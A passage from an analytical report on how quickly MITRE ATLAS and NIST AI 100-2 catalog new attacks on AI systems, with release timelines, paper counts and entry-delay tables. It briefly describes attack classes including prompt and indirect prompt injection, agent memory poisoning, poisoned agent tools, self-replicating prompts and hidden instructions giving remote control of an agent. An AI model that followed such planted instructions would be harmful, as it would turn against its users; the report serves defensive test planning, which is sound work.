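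The section on agents has no number in the index and names no attack class of its own. It mentions memory as something an agent may have, but not as a target. Six months later, ATLAS had separate entries for poisoning an agent's memory and for changing its configuration. A team using only NIST AI 100-2 could still test for memory poisoning, but it would have to come up with the attack on its own and would probably record it as indirect prompt injection.

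### Advice on testing

The 2025 edition also has more on testing, with a new section on evaluation. There, Vassilev and colleagues want researchers who propose a defense to try to break it as well, though they acknowledge that this is difficult and slow.

Elsewhere they caution that a test measures a model's weaknesses at only one moment. The result may change when new attacks appear, when developers train the model further or when it becomes more capable. They suggest continuing to test after deployment. Doing so would also reduce the damage from relying on an old edition, if the team adds new attacks rather than just repeating the original tests.

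### Attack numbers and the error on page x

The first two versions of AI 100-2 don't number attacks, so a plan based on either could cite an attack only by its name or heading, and several of those names and headings have since changed. The 2025 version has an index with 23 attack numbers, plus five for broad categories. Cisco says the index makes it easier for other documents to refer to particular techniques.

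The numbers don't match kinds of attack one to one, so counting the numbers in a plan is a poor way to measure how much it covers. Model poisoning has three numbers, depending on whether it affects availability, integrity or the supply chain. Prompt injection has only one, which appears under four goals.

The index also omits fine-tuning circumvention, knowledge base poisoning, NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017. The text uses the last two for indirect prompt injections that make a system unavailable or slow it down. A team that builds its list from the index alone, without checking the text, will miss all four.

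The publication page for the 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues has two notices about corrections. The first is for the new file of April 1, 2025, which updated the authors' affiliations and improved the figure descriptions but did not change the attacks. The second, from June 3, reports an error on page x, to be corrected in a future update or revision.

Page x is the first page of the index. The notice doesn't describe the error, but both missing numbers belong on that page, so their absence could be the error NIST meant. Anyone who copies numbers from page x into a test plan should check them against the text.

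### What has NIST said about the next edition?

NIST's early statements gave no schedule for updates. In announcing the March 2023 draft by Vassilev and colleagues, NIST said future updates were likely. In both the draft and the January 2024 edition, the authors said they expected to update the report regularly, but they did not define "regularly".

In its March 2025 announcement, NIST said that it "plans to update this report annually" and that it was working with the US and UK AI institutes, industry and academia to maintain it. In the edition itself, NIST said only that it intended to update the report as new developments emerged.

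Under NIST's plan for annual editions, the next one was due around March 2026. The publication page for the 2025 edition lists no successor, so NIST appears to be more than six months behind. Even with annual editions, the delay before a new attack was covered would average six months, plus the time NIST needs for writing and review.

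## How does a new attack get into each catalog?

A new attack often gets into ATLAS because someone outside the ATLAS team reports it or proposes an entry. It gets into NIST AI 100-2 when a small group of authors reviews the research and decides to include it. ATLAS can move fast, and in February 2026 MITRE published an analysis of four attacks on an AI agent six days after the latest of them. NIST takes months even without delays, and an attack that misses one edition has to wait for the next.

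### The steps for ATLAS

MITRE's release notes and blog posts point to five steps:

1. Someone carries out or demonstrates an attack and describes it in public, or reports it to MITRE in confidence.
2. That person, a partner company or MITRE's own staff proposes a technique or a case study.
3. MITRE drafts the entry, or adapts the proposal to fit the catalog.
4. MITRE clears the text for public release.
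5. MITRE publishes the entry in the next release.

Somebody has to notice an attack before a catalog of observed attacks can list it. This first step can be the longest, and MITRE has little control over it. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on Ray, a program that runs AI workloads on groups of computers. One of Ray's interfaces had no authorization check, and security scans didn't cover this because of a dispute over whether it was a flaw or a feature. Attackers used the interface for seven months to steal data and computing power.

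Anyone can send the ATLAS team a case study. MITRE also opened a database for AI incidents in September 2024. According to Dark Reading's *MITRE Launches AI Incident Sharing Initiative*, anyone can submit an incident, but the anonymized data goes to a community of collaborators. These collaborators may therefore learn about an attack before it appears in the public catalog.

A submission might not lead to an entry. MITRE's older catalog, ATT&CK, gives priority to behavior that attackers commonly use and that has clear public references, according to its contribution page. ATLAS may have different rules, but if it follows the same ones, a completely new attack is at a disadvantage because it isn't common yet.

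The time between drafting and release ranges from about 11 days for the Lateral Movement tactic to at least 11 months for Command and Control. Neither tactic is a new attack, so these times may be a poor guide to how MITRE treats something urgent.

Clearance is probably quick. Both the September 2025 release notes and the February 2026 analysis have a clearance number, and MITRE fitted the whole of the later job, clearance included, into six days after the last attack. (An urgent report may have jumped the queue.)

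ATLAS also borrows some entries from ATT&CK. Colter and colleagues say ATLAS will update to match each new version of ATT&CK. These updates mainly affect ordinary intrusion steps, which others have usually documented long before ATLAS adds them.

### What evidence does ATLAS need?

MITRE requires different evidence for each of the three maturity levels. A laboratory experiment is enough for "feasible". "Demonstrated" requires a successful red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system, and "realized" requires an incident in which a real attacker used the technique.

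ATLAS can therefore list an attack that exists only in a research paper. MITRE introduced the levels in September 2025, when most of the techniques were already in the catalog, so they are a way to grade entries, not a requirement for adding them. But someone has to propose the attack, and the project that has supplied many recent entries started from incidents and realistic red-team exercises.

ATLAS's maturity levels depend on what MITRE knows. This matters for military systems because a government with a working attack on another country's targeting model is unlikely to report it to MITRE, so the technique could remain "feasible" long after someone has used it. ATLAS now lets users filter techniques by maturity, but a test team that viewed only realized techniques would miss indirect prompt injection, which ATLAS grades as demonstrated.

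### The Secure AI project

Secure AI is a joint project of the ATLAS team and MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, where companies work with MITRE on security research. The project aims to speed up the development of ATLAS "to meet industry needs" (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, *Secure AI*). In its 2024 call for participants, *Industry Leaders Expand Threat-Informed Defense to AI-Enabled Systems*, the Center invited companies to contribute expertise, money and incident data.

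*Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) reports that the first phase had 16 supporters. That phase produced case studies in September 2024, and research on them led to four new techniques. One is Publish Hallucinated Entities, in which an attacker creates a harmful version of something a model has invented, such as a software package, under the same name. The four techniques probably account for part of the October 2024 release.

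Members also brought in threats, but these didn't always need new entries. Colter and colleagues report that Booz Allen Hamilton gathered material on membership inference and that Verizon pointed to a person who regularly publishes ways around the restrictions on new models. ATLAS already had techniques for both. Standard Chartered helped identify another threat, in which attackers alter a model's weights to remove its safety training, but this threat isn't among the four techniques that came out of the case studies.

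Cunningham and Dotter list 16 members for the phase that ended in April 2026. Colter and colleagues had also named ten of them. Five of the 16 are banks: Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds, National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered. The rest include Microsoft, Siemens, HCA Healthcare and several security companies.

Cunningham and Dotter give a total of more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, so the project may account for about half of the 87 entries ATLAS gained between October 2024 and August 2026. But the two counts don't cover exactly the same period, and Cunningham and Dotter's total might include entries that other companies helped to write.

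The membership probably affects which attacks MITRE hears about. Banks and software companies run chatbots and office agents, so they have good reason to propose attacks on those. Neither list includes an armed force, although Booz Allen Hamilton does a lot of defense work. Members might have no reason to propose an attack on a model that reads radar images, in which case MITRE might hear of it only through its own government work.

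### Zenity's agent techniques

A whole batch of new ATLAS entries can come from outside MITRE. For the September 2025 release, Zenity and MITRE adapted 14 of the 15 new entries from the AI Agents Attack Matrix, an open-source list that Zenity maintains. The matrix combines Zenity's own research with other published work.

This arrangement saved MITRE much of the work of finding and describing the attacks. It also meant that part of the delay occurred outside ATLAS, because an attack had to be added to Zenity's matrix first and then wait for the rest of the batch before ATLAS included it. A tester who needed agent attacks earlier in 2025 might have found some of them in Zenity's matrix.

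Zenity benefits commercially if companies see agents as a separate source of risk. That doesn't make the attacks less real, but it may affect which ones get written up. A company's researchers tend to study the problems its products address, so an attack that no product stops may go unreported.

A vendor can also influence how finely the catalog divides a subject. Seven of the 14 entries are sub-techniques, and four of the 14 concern ways of finding out how an agent is configured. Someone who counted entries could overestimate how many separate attacks there are. But MITRE adapted the material before publishing it, and its release notes list no new mitigations, so the release didn't add an endorsement of the kind of product Zenity sells.

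### OpenClaw and the faster route

OpenClaw is an AI agent that can act across its user's computer and online accounts without constant supervision. In a report dated February 9, 2026, MITRE (2026) analyzed four OpenClaw cases, all the work of security researchers.

| Date of case | What researchers found or showed | Days until MITRE's report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 25 | Hundreds of control interfaces were open to the internet, with access to stored credentials | 15 |
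| January 26 | An add-on with hidden instructions could run code on the user's computer | 14 |
| February 1 | One click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the computer | 8 |
| February 3 | Hidden instructions in a web page could give an attacker lasting remote control of the agent | 6 |

MITRE reported seven new techniques from its OpenClaw investigation. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) credits the Secure AI project lead and the Center's research team as contributors. AI Era lists one technique in the report, Escape to Host, among the additions in ATLAS version 5.4.0, which came out the same month as the report.

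MITRE had added at least five of the techniques in the report's main table to ATLAS in the September 2025 release, including those for poisoning an agent's context and changing its configuration. Its analysts could therefore match much of what they saw to existing entries and had to write new ones only for the rest.

MITRE published so quickly that it listed the defenses for three techniques, including Escape to Host, as still under investigation. The table also doesn't mark which seven techniques are new. MITRE calls those seven unique to OpenClaw, but in the next sentence it says that all the techniques had been "demonstrated or realized elsewhere", so testers of other agents have reason to check for the new ones too.

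I don't expect most attacks to be added this quickly. OpenClaw was spreading rapidly, and researchers were publishing attacks on it almost daily. Cunningham and Dotter describe the rapid process as a response to major AI events, so an attack that gets little attention will probably go through the ordinary steps.

### How NIST chooses attacks

NIST AI 100-2 does not accept submitted entries. Outsiders can send comments, but the authors decide what to include. The March 2023 draft had two authors, Alina Oprea of Northeastern University and Apostol Vassilev of NIST. Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson of the security company Robust Intelligence joined them for the January 2024 edition. Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute and Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute joined for the March 2025 edition.

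The 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2 covers "the most widely studied and currently effective attacks". This delays the inclusion of a new attack, because other researchers need time to study it first. The report also reviews the defenses against each major class of attack, which adds to the work. MITRE left the defenses for later when it published on OpenClaw, but Vassilev and colleagues can't easily do the same with a section of their report.

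When NIST called for public comments on the draft of the 2023 edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, its first question was about the latest attacks, and it deliberately kept the comment period long. The final edition added the chapter on generative AI. It's hard to know how much of that came from the comments, because the authors also had ten months to read new research and had gained two colleagues from industry.

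The last step is approval by NIST's Editorial Review Board. The board approved the first final edition on January 2, 2024, two days before publication, and the second on March 20, 2025, four days before. NIST doesn't say when the board received either manuscript, so the review itself could have taken longer than those few days.

Vendors also help write this catalog. Two of the 2025 edition's six authors worked for Robust Intelligence, an AI security company now owned by Cisco. Cisco's post about the edition recommends real-time detection of prompt injection, which is the kind of product AI security companies sell. The risk of biased selection is probably smaller than with Zenity's batch, since the other four authors came from government and a university.

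### Did the 2025 edition have a public draft?

NIST probably did not release a draft of the 2025 edition of AI 100-2 for public comment. The publication page for that edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, shows no draft or comment period, whereas the 2023 draft had its own page with both. A NIST bulletin announcing the 2025 edition mentions no draft between the guidelines published in January 2024 and the "finalized" version. Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) also treats the January 2024 edition as the initial version.

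The main evidence to the contrary is in the acknowledgments, where the authors thank people who commented on "the draft version". But they may have carried that sentence over from the January 2024 edition by Vassilev and colleagues, which has almost the same one. They could also mean comments on the 2024 edition itself, which gave an email address for sending comments.

If there was no draft, NIST saved the months a round of comments takes, but outsiders lost their best chance to point out a missing attack before publication. A reader who noticed in March 2025 that the section on agents had no entry for memory poisoning could only write to NIST and wait for the next edition.

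### Why the two catalogs are late for different reasons

ATLAS depends on someone bringing an attack to MITRE's attention. Attacks on popular products are likely to be reported, because many researchers look for problems in those products and many companies want a warning. An attack that has appeared only in a specialist paper may qualify as feasible, but it could wait years if nobody proposes it or tries it on a realistic system.

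NIST's authors look for papers on new attacks themselves, so an attack can be listed without a victim or a sponsor. For example, their 2025 edition includes energy-latency attacks, which make a model waste time or power, and cites research rather than an incident. However, one striking demonstration may not be enough. Researchers have to follow it up, NIST's authors have to judge that it matters, and NIST has to publish another edition.

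A team testing an agent should therefore look for recent incidents as well as ATLAS entries, and a team testing an image classifier should also search recent papers. Neither team will find an attack that a hostile government has kept secret, so both teams also need people who can devise attacks of their own.

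## How fast does the attack literature grow, and how much of it is new in kind?

Researchers post roughly 3,000 papers a year on fooling AI models and on preventing it, and the number seems to be growing by about 10% a year. Few of them appear to describe a new attack class. Most apply a known attack to another kind of model, improve it slightly or propose a defense. The number of papers is therefore a poor guide to how many entries a catalog needs, although more papers do make a new attack harder to find.

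### How many papers are there?

The best long-running count comes from security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who kept a list of arXiv papers on adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in evasion. arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, often before a journal or conference has accepted them.

Carlini (2018), a page last updated in November 2019, described the list as unfiltered and said it had more than 1,000 papers. It had 13,697 when the updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group at Waseda has continued the list with a program that selects papers automatically.

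| Period | Papers added | Average per month | Selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2019 to mid-September 2025 | Up to 12,700 | Up to 182 | Carlini |
| Mid-September 2025 to September 1, 2026 | 2,806 | 244 | Waseda's program |
| August 2026 alone | 226 | 226 | Waseda's program |

These periods don't match calendar years, but they allow a rough estimate of growth. Between their midpoints, October 2022 and March 2026, the average rose from 182 papers a month to 244, or about 9% a year. The true rate is probably a little higher, because "more than 1,000" could mean well over 1,000, which would lower the earlier average.

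At 10% annual growth, the totals would be about 2,300 papers in 2023, 2,500 in 2024, 2,750 in 2025 and 3,000 in 2026. The figure for any single year could be far off, because the estimate assumes smooth growth and research on chatbots may have come in a burst. The estimate also assumes that Waseda's program includes papers about as readily as Carlini did. The August 2026 count was slightly below the monthly average for the preceding year, which is weak evidence against a surge this summer.

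### What do the counts include and leave out?

Waseda's program learned from Carlini's list which words are typical of papers on adversarial examples. It gives each new paper a score, and Waseda University lists those that score 40% or more. In a test on papers left out of its training, a random paper from Carlini's list had a 99.8% chance of scoring higher than a random paper from outside it.

Most papers on arXiv are about other subjects, so even a low error rate lets in a fair number of irrelevant papers. For example, two papers in the August list don't appear, from their titles, to be about attacks on AI models. One, with a score of 73%, is about using machine learning to detect SQL injection, an attack on databases. The other, with a score of 71%, is about recognizing AI-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil.

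The program gives higher scores to papers that resemble older ones, which is a more serious problem for anyone looking for new attack classes. Papers on variations of image attacks often score above 90%. A paper on poisoning the memory of OpenClaw, the agent that MITRE investigated in February, scored 79%, and one on attacks involving MCP servers, which connect agents to tools, scored 60%. A paper on an unfamiliar attack might score below 40% and not appear. So the count is probably too high for papers on adversarial examples and too low for attacks on AI systems in general.

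The list also leaves out anything that isn't on arXiv. This matters more for ATLAS than for NIST AI 100-2, because many ATLAS entries start from an incident or a company's own research, which may never become a paper.

The same group has a second list that may be more useful to a military test team. It covers the security of self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world. The list goes back to 2013 and sorts papers by the kind of machine under attack, so a team that tests drones could start there instead of searching thousands of papers on image classifiers.

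### How many of the papers describe a new attack class?

Judging only by their titles, about 21 of the 50 highest-scoring papers for August 2026 mainly present attacks, 22 present defenses, two do both, and the remaining five are benchmarks, analyses or surveys. So even before considering novelty, more than half would add nothing to a catalog of attacks, though some might belong in its material on defenses.

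Of the 23 papers that describe attacks, about 19 appear to cover evasion. Their targets include text-recognition software, robots and systems that detect people in thermal images. One paper covers backdoors, and another covers poisoning training data by changing its labels.

That leaves two candidates for a new class. In one, the attacker rewords a question so that a language model makes things up, which probably fits NIST's existing entry for misaligned outputs. In the other, the attacker fools the tools that auditors use to explain a model's decisions. This one has a better claim to its own test, because an ordinary evasion test checks the model's answer but not the explanation. A title isn't enough to settle either case, and a sample of 23 is small.

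The sample also favors familiar attacks, for the reason given above. Papers further down the August list cover hijacking a robot with instructions on a piece of paper and "a new attack vector" against models that keep learning after deployment. The robot attack is a form of indirect prompt injection, so both catalogs arguably cover it already. But a team that had tested indirect prompt injection only with web pages and emails would need to build a different test for a robot with a camera.

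Lorenz (2024) keeps a similar but informal list of papers, which shows the same pattern over a longer period. Lorenz names 19 common attack methods from 2014 to 2024. All 19 would fit under two of NIST's numbered categories, Evasion and Black-box Evasion, and 15 date from 2019 or earlier.

Six of the 19 even have "FGSM", short for "fast gradient sign method", in their names. The original method works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error, then shifts every pixel in the direction that increases the error. One successor repeats the process in smaller steps. Others make the altered image more likely to fool a model the attacker has never seen. Each of these improvements was useful and could justify a paper, but a catalog can cover all of them in one entry.

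The 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2 cites at least nine works that propose ways to evade a model when the attacker can see only its replies. The methods differ mainly in how many queries they need and how much information each reply must contain. The index lists all nine under one number.

Those differences can still determine the result of a test. If a system limits each user to a few hundred queries, an attack that needs many thousands will fail, but one that needs fewer may succeed.

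The 2025 edition has more than 400 references and 23 numbered attack classes, or about 18 references per class. This ratio overstates the number of attack papers per class, because the references also include defenses, a textbook and product announcements, and at least three papers appear twice. The January 2024 edition already cited at least 345 works.

The NIST report's part on predictive AI gained only one index entry between March 2023 and March 2025, while researchers posted about 5,000 papers, by the estimates above. Some of those papers were about generative AI, and NIST may have overlooked a class or two, but the August titles suggest that most of the work on predictive AI consists of variants of known classes.

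New classes of attack seem to come in bursts when people start using a new kind of system, such as generative AI, so an average rate per year would be misleading. The paper by Greshake and others was one of perhaps 2,300 posted in 2023, but it was the source of most of the examples of indirect prompt injection in the January 2024 edition of NIST AI 100-2, and it changed the catalog more than almost any of the others.

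### How current are the works that NIST cites?

The table counts the first 272 references in the 2025 edition by the year printed in each. The references are listed alphabetically by author, so the rest are probably not much older or newer.

| Year | References |
| --- | --- |
| Before 2017 | 29 |
| 2017 | 18 |
| 2018 | 20 |
| 2019 | 31 |
| 2020 | 22 |
| 2021 | 36 |
| 2022 | 27 |
| 2023 | 43 |
| 2024 | 41 |
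| 2025 | 0 |
| No date | 5 |

The median year in the reference list is 2021, so a typical reference was between three and four years old when the edition came out. Many of the ideas are older, because the list often gives the year of a later version. For example, it gives 2019 for BadNets, which first appeared two years earlier.

The newest references are a better guide than the median age to how current the edition was. A high median age isn't a fault in itself, because a classification should cite the papers that introduced each class, and most classes for predictive AI are old.

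The newest dated work among the 272 is AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful requests. It is from October 2024, five months before the NIST report was published. One of its authors, Xander Davies, is also an author of the report, so the team didn't have to search for it. The next newest, from August 2024, is a study of data poisoning in language models. Several web pages in the list also have access dates in August, which suggests the team did much of its reading by then, about seven months before publication.

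Work on the 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2 had not stopped completely by December 2024, when at least three web pages, including the ATLAS website, were looked up for it. But an attack published that autumn had a much smaller chance of getting in than one published in the spring. From the end of August 2024, researchers probably posted about 1,500 papers before the edition's release and close to 6,000 up to now.

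The 41 references from 2024 make up 15% of the dated references. Judging by their titles, about 14 of them mainly present attacks, and at least three of those 14 first appeared on arXiv in 2023. The rest of the 41 include defenses, benchmarks, software documentation and a page about research grants. So most of the edition's evidence was already available when the previous edition came out in January 2024, although the newer attack papers account for some of the most important additions, such as knowledge base poisoning and fine-tuning circumvention.

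### Are the catalogs falling behind?

ATLAS gained 66 entries between September 2025 and August 2026, an increase of 59%. Over almost the same period, Waseda's additions increased the total number of papers on Carlini's list by 20%, and NIST AI 100-2 didn't grow. These figures suggest that ATLAS is catching up with the literature and NIST AI 100-2 is falling further behind, but growth rates alone can't establish either conclusion.

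ATLAS may have been working through a backlog. If MITRE spent 2026 adding attacks that researchers had published in 2023, the catalog would grow quickly while still trailing some attacks by years. Also, not all 66 entries are new attack classes.

NIST AI 100-2 could stay complete for years without a revision if researchers published only variants of known attacks. For agents, however, ATLAS has added many attacks since March 2025. The evidence that NIST AI 100-2 has a gap there comes from comparing its entries with those in ATLAS, not from the number of papers published.

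If about 46% of Waseda's 2,806 papers contain attacks, as in the August sample, that makes about 1,300 attack papers in a year. ATLAS added 66 entries in eleven months. Assuming every entry was a new class, more than one attack paper in 20 would have had to introduce its own new class for ATLAS to fall behind.

The August sample can't rule that out, because two of its 23 papers are doubtful candidates, and the rate is nearly one in 12 if both count and zero if neither does. I guess the real rate is well below one in 20, since researchers have strong reasons to build on an attack that already has benchmarks and known defenses. But even a low rate could leave ATLAS behind on particular subjects. For example, the 66 entries on agents and intrusion steps don't help a team whose system reads radar images.

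The main problem with the growth in papers is probably that it makes new classes of attack harder to find. At 3,000 papers a year, one person would have to check about 12 each working day to cover them all. NIST's six authors could check two each, which is manageable as a full-time job but not alongside other work. A program like Waseda's can shorten the list, but as long as it learns from older papers, it will tend to rank the least familiar attacks near the bottom.

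## How long have new attack classes taken to enter the catalogs?

The nine attack classes compared below took a median of 16 months to get from their first public description into ATLAS. The fastest took eight months and the slowest 31. The median is 12 months when counted from the demonstration that made each attack widely known. For NIST AI 100-2, the median is at least 17 months if the three classes it still doesn't name are included, and 11 months if they are left out.

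The release schedule accounts for about two months of the delay in ATLAS and more of the delay at NIST, where editions are much further apart.

### Which dates count?

The entry delay is the time between the first public description of an attack class and the first public edition that names it. ATLAS's data file also gives a creation date for every entry, but that date is a poor substitute for the publication date.

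The created-date of an ATLAS entry is sometimes earlier than its release. For example, the Command and Control tactic has a created-date of April 11, 2024, but MITRE released no version of ATLAS that month and released the tactic at least eleven months later.

An entry's created-date can also be later than its publication. MITRE's September 2025 notes list Triggered, a sub-technique of prompt injection, as new, but its created-date is November 4, 2025. LLM Prompt Self-Replication and Discover LLM Hallucinations were both in the October 2024 data that dogesec queried, but their created-date in MITRE's July 2026 file is March 12, 2025.

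Reorganizing the catalog can also reset the date recorded for an attack. Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool was reportedly added in February 2026, but the July file has no technique with that name. It has a sub-technique called AI Agent Tools, under Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, with a created-date of July 31. The numbering skips AML.T0104, which may have been the old entry. Anyone using only the July file would think ATLAS listed this attack about five months later than it did.

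The end date used here is the first release that contained the entry, as far as release notes and old copies of the data show. Identifiers help fill gaps in those records, because MITRE seems to assign them roughly in order. For example, LLM Prompt Self-Replication (AML.T0061) was in the October 2024 data, so Publish Hallucinated Entities (AML.T0060) almost certainly was too.

The start date is harder to determine, because a famous attack has often appeared earlier in a paper that few people noticed. The comparison therefore uses two start dates, the first public description, which the definition of entry delay requires, and the best-known demonstration, usually on a real product. Catalog maintainers could hardly have missed the attack after that demonstration.

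Two of the start dates come from documents that MITRE links to in its data file: Microsoft's November 3, 2025 post on the SesameOp malware and a June 2020 paper on attacks that waste a model's energy. The other dates follow the usual account of who published first and are probably right to within a month or two. An earlier description of any of these attacks could still turn up, which would make the delay longer.

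### Unfinished delays and broad entries

An attack that neither catalog has listed has no entry delay yet. Leaving such attacks out of a comparison drops the slow cases and makes the catalog look faster than it is. But an attack that researchers described 18 months ago and that is still missing has a delay of at least 18 months, which is often enough to place it above or below the median.

Broad entries cause a different problem. An old entry may already cover a new attack, in which case the delay could be zero. In its entry on AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, MITRE separates four ways for hostile text to reach an agent:

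- The attacker plants it in a data source that the agent's tool treats as a source of information.
- The attacker submits it through one of the victim's public applications, such as a help desk.
- The agent reads it on the attacker's own website.
- A malicious tool returns it as a result.

ATLAS now has a separate entry for each of the four. In all of them, the model reads text from an attacker and may follow it as an instruction. ATLAS has defined indirect prompt injection this way since October 2023, so it has arguably covered all four since then.

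A team that had tested an agent only with hostile web pages would know little about how it behaves when one of its tools is malicious. This comparison therefore counts a class as listed only once a catalog names its mechanism specifically enough for a reader to see that the class needs a test. This criterion is a judgment, and in one case, energy-latency attacks, it changes the result by almost five years.

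### How much of the delay comes from the schedule?

The earlier estimate of 2.2 months for ATLAS assumes that attacks appear at random times and have to wait only for the next release.

The chance that the attack falls in a particular gap between editions is proportional to the length of the gap. A seven-month gap in a period of 33 months catches 7 in 33 attacks. On average an attack arrives halfway through its gap, so it waits half the gap's length. Multiplying the chance by the wait for each gap and adding up the results gives:

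mean wait = sum of the squared gaps ÷ (2 × sum of the gaps)

The gaps between ATLAS releases from January 2023 to October 2025 were 1, 2, 6, 3, 2, 7, 5, 1, 4, 1 and 1 months. The average time from a random date in that period to the next release was therefore 2.2 months (the sum of the squared gaps, 147, divided by twice the sum of the gaps, 66).

The average gap was three months, but the average wait would be half that, 1.5 months, only if all the gaps were equal. Half of all attacks would wait less than 1.8 months, and 18% would wait more than four.

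NIST AI 100-2 has had only two gaps between editions, of 10 and 15 months, if the March 2023 draft counts as an edition. The formula then gives a mean wait of 325 ÷ 50, or 6.5 months. The earlier estimate of about seven months used only the two final editions. Including the 2019 draft, which had a different number, would add a gap of 40 months and raise the mean wait to 14.8 months. With so few gaps, the formula describes the past but is little help in predicting what NIST will do. The current gap is still open, and if NIST published a new edition today, the mean wait would rise from 6.5 to about 7.5 months.

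Both results are based on the assumption that attacks appear at random times. In practice they tend to follow new products, so several can appear early in the same long gap between revisions, and all of them then take longer than average to enter the catalogs.

### Delays in ATLAS

Delays in the table are in whole months, so each could be off by almost a month in either direction. An asterisk marks an inferred ATLAS date. "Releases missed" counts the known releases between the best-known demonstration and the listing, excluding any in the same month as the demonstration.

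| Attack class | First description | Best-known demonstration | First in ATLAS | Delay from first description | Delay from demonstration | Releases missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | Sep 2022 | Sep 2022 | Oct 2023 | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | Feb 2023 | Feb 2023 | Oct 2023 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Self-replicating prompts | Feb 2023 | Mar 2024 | Oct 2024 | 20 | 7 | 0 |
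| Invented software packages | Jun 2023 | Jun 2023 | Oct 2024* | 16 | 16 | 3 |
| Poisoning of retrieval databases | Oct 2023 | Feb 2024 | Mar 2025* | 17 | 13 | 2 |
| Agent memory poisoning | Feb 2023 | May 2024 | Sep 2025 | 31 | 16 | 4 |
| Poisoned agent tools | Apr 2025 | Apr 2025 | Feb 2026* | 10 | 10 | At least 4 |
| Misuse of AI service interfaces | Aug 2023 | Nov 2025 | Feb 2026* | 30 | 3 | 0 or 1 |
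| Energy-latency attacks | Jun 2020 | Jun 2020 | Jun 2021* | 12 | 12 | – |
| Altered physical objects | 2016 | 2016 | Jun 2021* | Not counted | Not counted | – |

The delays range from three to 16 months, measured from each attack's best-known demonstration. In five of the eight cases with a release count, MITRE published at least two releases before the one that listed the attack. So MITRE usually had an earlier release that could have included the attack, but no entry was ready.

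Prompt injection is the clearest example. It was named in September 2022 and entered ATLAS with the generative AI update in October 2023, about 13 months later. MITRE published four releases in the first seven of those months, and all four almost certainly left it out. The team was still adding other entries during that time. On February 28, 2023, it drafted two on ordinary intrusion steps, breaking into internet-facing programs and running commands.

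Indirect prompt injection entered the catalog in the same update, but its delay was five months shorter because Greshake and others described it that much later. When a catalog adds attacks in batches, the newest attack in each batch has the shortest delay, so a short delay doesn't mean that MITRE considered an attack urgent.

The delay for self-replicating prompts can be measured from two points. Greshake and others described an injected message that makes an email assistant pass it on, and the January 2024 edition of NIST AI 100-2 includes that attack. In March 2024, another group used such messages to build a working worm, a program that copies itself from one system to the next. ATLAS listed the attack in its next release after that. Of the nine attacks, this is the only one that ATLAS clearly added without an intervening release.

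In June 2023, a security researcher described how attackers could publish harmful software packages under names that a language model had invented. ATLAS added the attack 16 months later, by way of the Secure AI project. The attacker only has to ask the model ordinary questions to learn which names it invents, which may be why people looking for attacks on models were slow to propose this one.

Poisoning of retrieval databases started as an attack on search. In October 2023, researchers showed that a planted passage could be retrieved for many different queries. By February 2024, others had used planted passages to control a language model's answers. ATLAS covers both attacks in its RAG Poisoning entry, which it probably added in March 2025. The entry wasn't in the October 2024 data, it wasn't new in September 2025, and its created date is in March 2025, a month with a release.

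The longest delay is for agent memory poisoning. In February 2023, Greshake and others reported an experiment in which an injection saved in a simple memory store took effect again in a later session. Few products had such a memory at the time. In May 2024, a researcher planted false memories in ChatGPT, which had recently gained the feature. ATLAS had four more releases before it added the attack in September 2025, in the batch adapted from Zenity's matrix.

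The 31-month delay therefore includes a long period when the attack had hardly any targets. Its absence from ATLAS made little difference to someone testing an ordinary chatbot in 2023, but it could have mattered a lot to someone testing an agent with a memory in early 2025.

A poisoned agent tool looks harmless but has hidden instructions in its description or does something extra when an agent uses it. Invariant Labs, a security company, described the attack in April 2025. That September, a real tool for sending email secretly copied every message to an outsider.

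If Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool did come out in February 2026, the delay was ten months. The main entry, AI Agent Tool Poisoning, has a creation date of March 30, and its three sub-techniques date from July 31. A third entry covers the moment when the victim's agent calls the tool. PromptRiskDB's *Poisoned AI Agent Tool* lists its maturity level as realized but gives no date. If MITRE published that entry before February, the delay is shorter.

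The quickest case is SesameOp, malware that hid the attacker's commands in normal-looking traffic to OpenAI's Assistants API, which developers use to build assistants. MITRE lists the resulting technique, AI Service API, as created on December 24, 2025, 51 days after Microsoft's post about the malware. But Zenity, which contributed the case study, says the technique was added in the first ATLAS update of 2026, which came out in February at the latest.

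In August 2023, researchers had already published a working example of malware that used ChatGPT to relay its commands. Counted from that paper, the delay is 30 months instead of three. MITRE acted quickly once a real attacker had used the method, which fits a catalog that depends on incidents.

### Attacks on hardware and perception

Energy-latency attacks use inputs that make a model do as much computation as possible, which wastes power and slows its answers. This could matter for battery-powered drones or sensors. The paper that introduced these attacks appeared in June 2020, four months before the first version of ATLAS.

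In the July 2026 ATLAS file, the entry Denial of AI Service has a creation date of May 2021. Its description covers both floods of requests and inputs designed to need "heavy amounts of useless compute". If that wording dates from 2021, ATLAS has covered attacks using such inputs since its launch, 12 months after the 2020 paper. But Resource-Intensive Queries, the entry that cites the paper, has a creation date of March 30, 2026. If only that entry counts, the delay is about 70 months.

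Using 70 months instead of 12 raises the median by only one month, from 16 to 17 when measured from the first description and from 12 to 13 when measured from the demonstration.

Most attacks on perception predate ATLAS, so they don't show how long new attacks take to enter it. In 2016, researchers fooled image classifiers with printed photographs and a facial-recognition system with printed eyeglass frames. ATLAS launched in 2021 with an entry on access to the physical environment. The table therefore excludes this five-year gap.

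A recent ATLAS sub-technique on physical countermeasures covers more than attacks on the model itself. The copy held by MISP, a project for sharing threat information, lists disguises, decoys and printed patterns, along with laser pointers and other lights that interfere with a sensor. Researchers had blinded a car's camera with light by 2015. It is uncertain which ATLAS release first included the sub-technique, so it has no row in the table.

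### Delays in NIST AI 100-2

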